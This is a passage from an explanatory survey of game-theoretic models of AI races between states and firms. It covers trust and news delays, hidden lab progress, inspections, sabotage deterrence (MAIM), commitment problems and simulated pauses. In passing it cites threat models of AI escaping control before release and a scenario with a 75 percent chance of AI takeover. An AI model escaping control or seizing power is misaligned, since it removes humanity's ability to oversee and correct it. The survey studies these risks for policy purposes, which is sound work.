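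1/*ω* + 13.6/(*ω* − 18.3)

for any *ω* above 18.3. An average delay of 0.01 limits the overshoot to 0.18 and the chance of disaster to about 16 percent. A delay of 0.001 limits the chance of disaster to about 1.5 percent. These are worst cases across all equilibria, so the true risk could be much lower.

### A rival that might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is rational with probability *p* and otherwise never stops, whatever it sees, so *p* measures how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational. They call the type that never stops "crazy", but a government that saw no danger in superintelligence would behave the same way.

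Two rational firms can escape the race in two ways. Both can stop at the start without waiting for news, or one can stop first and the other follow when it finds out. With the original numbers and an average delay of 2, the outcome depends on trust as follows.

| Trust | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Low: below 8.7% | Both firms race until disaster |
| Medium: 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms stop at once, or both firms race until disaster |
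| High: above 17.4% | Rational firms can stop at once, and a permanent race between them is unlikely if trust is well above the threshold |

In the high zone, a firm that expected its rival to hold out for news would do better to stop first. The probability that two rational firms race forever is therefore at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). If each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or not, this limit is 4.4 percent.

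Faster news can hurt at some levels of trust, as the next table shows with trust held at 8.3 percent. A permanent race is worth 1.18 in every row.

| Average delay | Stop at once, if a rational rival does too | Wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first, if a rational rival waits for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

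When the delay is 4, a firm that waits for proof bears the risk for a long time, so a rational firm stops without it. When the delay is 2, proof comes soon enough to be worth waiting for. Each firm then waits for the other, neither stops, and the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. At a delay of 0.5, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow. As the delay shortens, early stopping disappears at about 2.3 and returns at about 0.56, now with one firm stopping first and the other following.

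In this example, faster news can do this harm only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. At higher trust, faster news moves the firms straight from the medium zone to the high one. If trust is below 4.7 percent, even instant news cannot stop the race. For the less patient firms described earlier, that threshold rises to 35 percent. Better surveillance is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that the rival government understands the danger and could act on it.

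Two of the model's assumptions make restraint easier: news of a rival's stop is conclusive, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A state, however, might see a rival close one laboratory without knowing whether another had opened, so it could never be sure that it was following a real stop. If a rival could fake a stop, waiting for news would be worth less, and so would stopping first in the hope that an honest rival would believe it.

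### Progress inside the laboratory

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers hidden acceleration. AI companies develop models internally before they release them, so outsiders' knowledge of what a company can do is out of date. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees a capability only when the company deploys it, and until then the capability produces neither profit nor danger.

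Two firms are pacing when their deployed models advance exactly as fast as safety research. If one secretly races, the other cannot respond until time *L* has passed. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed of safety research. It keeps that lead even if the other firm then races too. Pacing lasts only if this lead is too small to justify the risk of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh define *L*\* as the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium. They give no numerical value, but their formula yields one. Take the earlier example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2 and *r* = 3, and let the hazard be a constant *h* whenever capability is above the safety threshold. Permanent pacing is then worth 0.4 to each firm, and secretly racing is worth

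1/*a* − 0.5e^(−*aL*)/(*a*(*a* + 0.5)),

where *a* = 1.5 + *h*. Setting this equal to 0.4 gives

*L*\* = −ln(2(1 − 0.4*a*)(*a* + 0.5))/*a*.

In the last column, one unit of time is ten years, so the discount rate is 30 percent a year and a hazard of 0.6 is 6 percent a year.

| Hazard | Longest lag *L*\* | In years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
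| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 |
| 1.0 or more | Pacing survives any lag | Pacing survives any lag |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm prefers to pace even if its rival would never respond to cheating, because the extra profit from racing isn't worth the danger. Neither firm needs to watch or threaten the other. But racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger, because once a rival is racing from a tie, a firm that slows down gives up profit without making anyone safer.

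These figures suggest that a lag of a few months would rarely matter, but they probably understate the harm secrecy would do between states. In the model, an undeployed system is harmless and gives its owner no advantage. A real laboratory could use an undeployed system to speed up its own research, and that system could escape control before its release. If the first superintelligence were decisive, a state might also win before its rival learned that the system existed.

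Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an evaluator working inside the company. They give the example of METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models. Such an evaluator would in effect shorten or remove the lag.

### Knowing how capable the rival is

An evaluator who checks whether a laboratory has slowed down also learns how capable its models are. In the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of capabilities could make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) extend that race model to ask when it does.

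Two states trade safety for speed under the same rules, but luck now helps to decide who wins. A state whose score, its capability minus its safety, is ahead by *k* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning. As *m* rises without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the original model.

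Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both their own and their rival's. They find that a race is never more dangerous when states know nobody's capability than when each knows only its own. A state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would help, so it is reluctant to do so.

With capabilities of up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. Public knowledge discourages a weak state from gambling, because the state can see that it is too far behind to win. But two states that can see they are close will both sacrifice safety to get ahead. This second effect is weak when luck matters a great deal, because sacrificing safety then gains them little. As *m* rises without limit, the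 formulas give a 20 percent risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability and about 49 percent under either private or public knowledge.

More decisive races are also generally more dangerous, which fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that uncertainty about who would win makes a pause easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the British and American governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States put speed ahead of safety.

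They sort four other cases by what states knew and how large the gap was.

| Case | Knowledge of capabilities | Gap with the leader | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles, 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |

In the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The space race began when Washington learned from Sputnik that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race.

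These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model. The missile case fits only loosely, because the United States was mistaken about the gap, whereas a state in the model has accurate expectations about an unknown rival. Still, the case shows that a state that exaggerates its progress to discourage a rival may convince the rival to race.

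Two extensions bear on superintelligence. If the loser's system can also cause a disaster, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and the risk rises whatever the states know. If one state fears disaster less than the other, the more careful state cuts its safety too. The second result differs from the earlier finding that a state may hold back even when its rival races, because here each state adjusts its safety by degrees and a reckless rival makes careful development less likely to win.

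The effect of disclosure therefore depends on the stage of the race. Early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, disclosure can stop weaker states from taking desperate risks. Near the end of a close race, it may intensify the contest. States that have agreed to limit their pace still need disclosure to detect cheating, but if the agreement collapses, both rivals will be well informed and know they are close.

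Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology with states that are clearly behind. *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes such a pact, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, so it needs no outside authority.

### Inspection can expose the side it reassures

Inspections look like an obvious remedy for hidden racing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the premise that a state can prove it is not arming by giving its rival enough access, so that neither has to trust the other. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms.

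They answer that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is cheating. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also shows how to attack the base. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter the inspected state from arming, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the agreement and using what it learned. When no level of monitoring does both, the agreement fails even if both states would be better off with it.

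Coe and Vaynman model one state that can arm and another that can respond with war or an arms build-up. A simplified example, which is not theirs, shows how inspections strong enough to deter cheating can give the inspecting state a reason to break the agreement. Suppose inspections catch cheating with probability *τ*. A state that cheats gains 3 if it escapes detection and loses 2 if it is caught, so it complies only if *τ* is at least 60 percent. The inspecting state loses 2 if it breaks the agreement but gains 4*τ* from using the information it has gathered, so it complies only if *τ* is at most 50 percent. No value of *τ* makes both states comply. If the information were worth 3*τ* instead, any *τ* between 60 and 67 percent would work.

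Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check them. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside, and they accepted inspections only where they judged the exposure mild.

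*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to find which are hardest to limit by agreement. It rates each one by how easily an observer could tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy used it. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so states could verify limits on them without revealing much else. Nuclear technology is harder to classify, but its uses are narrow enough for states to accept close inspections. Drones and cyber weapons are both hard to classify and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and states failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it.

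Advanced AI has much in common with technologies in the dead zone. The same model can write commercial software and help plan a military operation, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Training the most capable models is a more promising target for an agreement than AI as a whole, because it requires very large computing facilities that a state would struggle to hide. Satellites might find those facilities, but inspectors would probably need to see what the computers were doing to confirm that they were not training a superintelligence.

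That access could expose the leader's methods as well as its military secrets. In Gan's model, if inspectors passed those methods on, the leader could not safely pause for as long, even if the inspectors found no cheating. The follower worries that inspections might show the leader exactly which sites to attack.

A company can reduce this problem by admitting an evaluator that does not work for its competitors. Two governments could try the same with an international inspectorate, but each would have to believe that the inspectors were not also working for the other. A state that opens its laboratories without an agreement bears all of this risk. Its rival gets better evidence of its restraint, but may also gain the means to overtake it.

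## Sabotage, preventive attack and promises not to dominate

In the models so far, a state can respond to a racing rival only by changing its own speed. In practice, a follower can also sabotage the leader's project or go to war over it, and a leader can promise not to use its lead to dominate anyone.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has less to gain by racing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, present MAIM as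 an arrangement meant to last only some years, while states build up ways to verify each other's conduct. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt that nobody could enforce.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much a reliable threat could change. In the earlier example, waiting was worth −4, and going first was worthwhile for any prize above 1.25. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation holds the other side back, so waiting is worth 0. Tan calculates that a first strike is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

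(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*,

which is 6.25 with the same numbers. If each state could always stop the other from deploying, waiting would be worth 0 in the AGI race too, and a prize of 4 would no longer justify going first.

The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues leaves out sabotage, but a small addition shows when the threat of sabotage deters a state from racing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state got 6 if both held back and 6.6 if it raced alone. Suppose the rival holds back but can attempt sabotage. Real sabotage would sometimes fail, so assume half of all attempts succeed. A successful attempt cancels both the advantage and the danger of racing, and does further damage that lowers the target's payoff by 1.

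| Rival's policy | State holds back | State races |
|---|---|---|
| Never sabotages | 6 | 6.6 |
| Sabotages only a racing state | 6 | 5.8 |
| Sabotages the state whatever it does | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Sabotages only a racing state, with no further damage | 6 | 6.3 |

Only the policy in the second row makes restraint the better choice. If the rival attacks regardless of what the state does, the state has no reason to hold back. Racing is also the better choice if a restrained state has more than a 20 percent chance of suffering this damage because its rival wrongly thinks it is racing.

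The last row matches an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well keep racing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would also have to pay to protect its project and would face escalating responses. In the example, these extra losses would have to exceed 0.3 to make halting the better choice.

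The threat of sabotage must also be worth carrying out. If the rival discovers the race too late to catch up, it gets 3.4 by doing nothing and 6 if it sabotages the project successfully. An attempt with an even chance of success therefore raises its expected payoff by 1.3, before counting the risk of war. If war would reduce its payoff by 100, the threat is credible when the attempt carries a 1 percent risk of war but not when it carries a 2 percent risk. Greater danger from the race makes a threat of sabotage more credible, because the rival gains more by stopping the race, but it makes a threat to rejoin the race less credible.

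### Can the threat be made to work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can already disrupt one another's frontier projects, because the data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. MAIM depends on projects staying vulnerable, so its proponents advise states against hardening them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that only a narrow range of security levels would work, strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology but weak enough for rival governments to watch a project and sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better AI surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, leaving only open attacks.

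RAND analyst Mazarr doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that open attacks are a usable threat. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack could also prevent it, so a threat of sabotage may encourage a racing state to hurry.

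Another dispute is over when to attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, observes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone knows what counts as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. They add that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But the shift from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them happens inside a laboratory, so it is harder to see than a collapsed power grid.

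AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* develops this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They recommend an escalation ladder that starts with mild sabotage as a warning, along with talks about red lines and shared verification. Their point about fear is fair, since a government may consider an attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. But such a doctrine would lead both sides to prepare attacks in advance, and Mazarr expects the result to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

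*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that China acts to prevent this, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument would hold about half the time. There would also be a 13 percent chance that China acted and the United States did not back down, leading toward war.

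### Root's sequence of games

In MAIM, a state can avoid sabotage by holding back, but in the game Root starts from, it cannot. The United States and China play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate. But each state does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it, so both choose sabotage. The third row of the table above describes this case, where attacks on a restrained state remove its reward for restraint.

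Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the contest less stable. First, a breakthrough in AGI might bring "wonder weapons", which make it more dangerous to fall behind. Second, the two states might play repeatedly, which strengthens their incentive to compete. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, repetition could instead sustain restraint, because a state that defected faced punishment later. The two findings need not conflict, since a state may be unable to punish a rival that has gained a decisive weapon. Third, Root allows pre-emptive strikes, so each state has a reason to strike because it worries that its rival will strike first.

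Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others. A 5 percent annual chance of catastrophe, for example, becomes a 40 percent chance over ten years. Such risks give a state a reason to cooperate only if its own cooperation lowers them. Root has in mind cooperation on nonproliferation, and two states could work together to keep dangerous systems away from everyone else while still racing each other.

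### Why a promise may not prevent an attack

A leader that fears sabotage or war might try to reassure its rival. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why this can fail even if neither side misjudges the other. Suppose two states are dividing influence worth 10. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, but the war would destroy 2, so each could expect 4. One of them will soon have superintelligence and be able to take everything. It offers to leave its rival 5 permanently, which both prefer to war. But once it has superintelligence, it will gain by taking the rival's 5. The rival foresees this and attacks while it still can.

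Better information would not help, because the rival already understands its situation. The leader could compensate the rival in advance, but the compensation would have to be worth at least 4 to the rival and take a form that a superintelligence could not later seize. A leader that keeps superintelligence out of its own reach avoids the problem, because the balance of power never shifts.

Governments may not reason this way about AI. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which makes a preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively.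 MAIM depends on clear evidence of a rival's progress, so it depends on the same evidence that would make an attack most tempting. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already disagree over its status.

### Restraint in building and restraint in use

A state can show restraint in building AI, by pausing or pacing development, or in using it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines restraint in use, in which the United States would convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made that easy. A state could promise this and still develop AI as fast as possible, so restraint in use addresses the fear of domination but does nothing to prevent loss of control.

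In Patell and Guest's model, a leader sends a signal and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. Only the leader knows whether it is aggressive. Suppose each side loses 20 units in a war, the rival loses 100 if it is dominated, and an aggressive leader gains 50 by dominating while a restrained one gains nothing. The rival then attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 percent.

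The leader can try to reassure its rival with a costly signal, an action a state would be less willing to take if its promise were false. Patell and Guest compare four such signals.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Can it make the promise credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
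| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive leader will accept them too. It has even more reason than a restrained leader to avoid an attack, since it expects to gain 50 from domination afterwards. Deposits and tying hands work because they make domination unprofitable even for an aggressive leader.

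It is hard to make the penalty large enough. A penalty that would hurt a state today may mean little to a state with superintelligence, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have no leverage left. A deposit of money could become trivial if AI made the economy grow enormously. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone, so to avoid losing them the United States would have to overpower its rival and the host at once.

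The type shift problem is that a leader's intentions can change. A new government might take office, or the same one might become more ambitious as domination came within reach. With the numbers above, a rival that is sure of the leader's good intentions today will still attack if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that they will change. This assumes that a leader whose aims have changed will dominate. A penalty above 50 would also deter that leader, unless it valued domination more than its rival had expected. The problem is therefore worst for signals that reveal only what a government wants now, such as diplomacy or the appointment of cautious officials.

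A leader could go further and make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks the capabilities to dominate, or that refuses to use them even when its operator orders it to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the leader had no secret systems without these limits. Even an AI that seemed harmless might produce research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor that would not refuse. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, but these would have to be hard to fool and make up a large part of the leader's arsenal.

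Hendrycks and Khoja are more skeptical and say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example. But a rival does not need complete trust to refrain from war. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get one, or that the leader would use it to dominate. In one example, a rival puts the chances of these three things at 60, 80 and 50 percent, which makes the overall risk of domination 24 percent, and it attacks. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 40 percent, the risk falls to about 19 percent and the rival does not attack. Patell and Guest accordingly see more hope for restraint in using superintelligence when rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain overwhelming power than when they are certain it will.

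A credible promise not to use superintelligence to dominate others could also make it easier for states to hold off building it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the loser's disadvantage was enough to make a follower join the leader's pause.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also show restraint in using new capabilities, improve its intelligence on the other, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. The proposal resembles Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy, under which a state also would not try to win the race or restrict its pace. A state that invests to keep up may still push its rival to go faster.

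Mazarr and the proponents of MAIM give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants states to disperse, conceal and harden them so that nobody can hope to gain by striking first. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM bases stability on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption but think AI requires it, because a state that waited for proof of hostile intent might act too late.

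Their disagreement comes down to how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small advances, uneven across fields and slow to take effect, so that no single one would leave a rival helpless. In that case, a hardened data centre protects its owner without threatening anyone. If AI could instead improve itself to superintelligence within months, the same protection would let a state build one without interference. Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions matter as much as the facts. A government that expected a sudden leap would see its rival's hardening as preparation for one, even if progress turned out to be gradual.

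### Is a state that holds back alone safer?

The power to sabotage can partly replace trust. In the RAND model, a state in a trust game holds back if the chance *p* that its rival does the same exceeds *K*/*c*, the gain from racing alone divided by the harm. If the state can also stop a racing rival with probability *z*, the condition becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)*z* > *K*/*c*.

With *K* at 1.6 and *c* at 3, the right-hand side is 0.53. A state that thinks its rival has only a 20 percent chance of holding back would normally race. If it could also stop a racing rival half the time, the left-hand side would be 0.6, and it would hold back. The cost of sabotage doesn't affect this comparison, because a state that raced would have the same reason to sabotage its rival, but the sabotage still has to be worth attempting. In a prisoner's dilemma, *K*/*c* is above 1, so even certain success in stopping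 the rival would not be enough. A state in that position holds back only if it fears what the rival would do to the state's own project.

A leader that openly holds back removes its rival's main motive for a preventive attack more directly than any promise about later use could. A leader that slows down in secret, or moves its work into hardened sites, gives up speed and may still look as if it is preparing a breakout. Restraint offers no protection if the rival would attack anyway, as in Root's opening game.

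A leader that holds back also becomes more exposed to a follower that keeps going. It can accept this risk more easily if it could still disrupt the follower's project or is resilient enough to survive coming second. A follower that holds back alone gets less in return, because its restraint does not stop the leader from gaining overwhelming power. Its safety then depends on its ability to interfere with the leader's project or on the leader's restraint in using that power.

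## Calibrated simulations of pauses and agreements

The models discussed so far show the direction in which a longer lead, a greater danger or a slower rival shifts the players' choices. But most of their units are arbitrary, so a government can't use them to work out whether it could pause for three months or three years. A calibrated simulation can give an answer in months and probabilities, because the modeller sets its parameters to match outside estimates. The answer is only as reliable as those estimates. Nobody has yet observed a race to superintelligence, so the two simulations that bear most directly on one, both by the economist Li Gan, take their main inputs from a scenario.

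That scenario appears in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. It concerns a takeoff period that starts when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a step short of superintelligence. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Limits on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would cut that chance to about 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger. It also estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

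### What the simulation assumes

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower. Each country's compute, meaning its chips, data centres and electricity, doubles every six months whatever the country decides about AI development. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles research speed, so research capacity doubles once a year.

Running already capable models adds risk every month, and training stronger ones adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both risks. At full speed, a country spends half its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety research, and a year of safety research at that level cuts all later risk by 64 percent. If the country stops capability research and moves that compute to safety, a year of safety research cuts later risk by about 89 percent.

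Gan chose the value of safety research so that a one-year pause would reproduce the scenario's fall from 75 to 40 percent. The simulation therefore shows what follows if a pause makes AI safer, but cannot test whether it does.

### How long a leader can stop

Gan's first proposition is that a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its original lead, because the follower benefits less from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, as it catches up. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer the extra time. If the lead is six months and catching up takes 12, the follower closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

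Gan takes the 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project and works backwards to find what share of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. The share is 80 percent if the lead is six months, 94 percent if it is four and 58 percent if it is eight. Nobody has measured this share directly. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would erase a six-month lead in six months.

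Under the second proposition, a leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly than that, it loses the lead unless it finishes first. Even a slowdown that keeps the lead can shorten later catch-up time. With the same numbers, a leader that permanently halved its speed would stay ahead, but its catch-up time would shrink from 12 months towards about 7. It would then have less time to react if the follower sped up, and it could no longer stop for a year without losing its lead.

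In the full simulation, the leader can stay ahead by devoting only about 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research, because the follower's own research is so slow. But at that minimum, its lead shrinks almost to nothing.

### When the leader's caution raises the risk

The follower's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Gan assumes that the follower never slows down and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under different policies for the leader. In every column but the last, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either completes the takeoff, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. In the last column, the danger continues until both have finished.

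| Leader's policy | Shortest catch-up time (months) | Global risk | From leader's AI | From follower's AI | Global risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 9.9 | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 0.0 | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 0.0 | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Research 50%, safety 25% | 9.9 | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
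| Research 5%, safety 25% | 4.5 | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Research 0.85%, safety 25% | 0.0 | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Research 2.5%, safety 5% | 2.9 | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| Research 0.85%, safety 5% | 0.0 | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 1.5 | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 3.9 | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

A leader that pauses alone for 12 months cuts the global risk from 80 to 29 percent, provided it uses the time for safety research. If it serves customers instead, the risk falls only to 71 percent.

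The last two policies make the leader's own AI safer but raise the global risk. Without a follower, the ceiling on monthly risk would reduce the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models would reduce it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, the global risk rises to 97 and 87 percent, respectively. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and give the follower time to bring its own less safe AI to the same level. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period, and every such limit in the table leaves a lower global risk than these two rules. But a limit can be too strict. With safety at 25 percent, tightening the limit on research from 5 to 0.85 percent raises the global risk from 41 to 67 percent, because the longer takeoff gives the follower's AI more time to cause a catastrophe.

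The AI Futures Project prefers limits on risk because they slow development late, when AI is capable enough to help with safety. Gan simulates a ceiling that does not depend on what the rival does, and the result counts against that kind of rule. Under the project's proposal, by contrast, the United States would set the limit at a level it could meet while staying ahead of China, and would relax it if China sped up.

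A 12-month pause by the leader alone helps much less in the last column, where it reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. A follower that finishes later with poor safety can still cause the catastrophe that the leader avoided. If the leader shares its safety research and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk with the pause is 47 percent instead of 94.

A leader can also make a longer pause possible without an agreement. If better security halves the rate of diffusion, the longest pause rises from 12 to 15.2 months and the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent, again assuming that the first arrival ends the danger. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead, as chip restrictions might, raises the longest pause to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24 percent.

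The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory that resumes after a pause with more compute and so passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In one example, an early pause lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. The benefit of the early pause assumes that the danger of training rises only in proportion to speed. If the danger rose faster, rushing to catch up could make the early pause harmful.

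### Paying for a mutual pause

If both countries pause for 12 months, the global risk is 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent the leader can achieve alone. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent. But if the danger continues until both countries have finished, the risk with a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

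Gan uses the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier to test whether such a pause would hold. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a mutual race. A country that breaks out, or secretly advances, gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time. The countries first agree on monitoring and pay for it, and then each decides whether to keep its promise to pause. If monitoring exposes a breakout in time, the rival resumes development and both countries get 1.0, as in a mutual race.

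The response window is the time available to respond. If the follower breaks out, the window equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout, because the expected payoff from breaking out is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than pausing. If the window for detection is 12 months, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a breakout is sufficient. This monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 that each gains by pausing instead of racing, so both would accept it.

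Deterrence at this level is fragile because a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The pause is therefore safe only if each government correctly judges how much the other wants to get ahead. Racing by both countries also remains an equilibrium, so affordable monitoring makes a pause possible but does not ensure that they choose it.

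### The agreement clock

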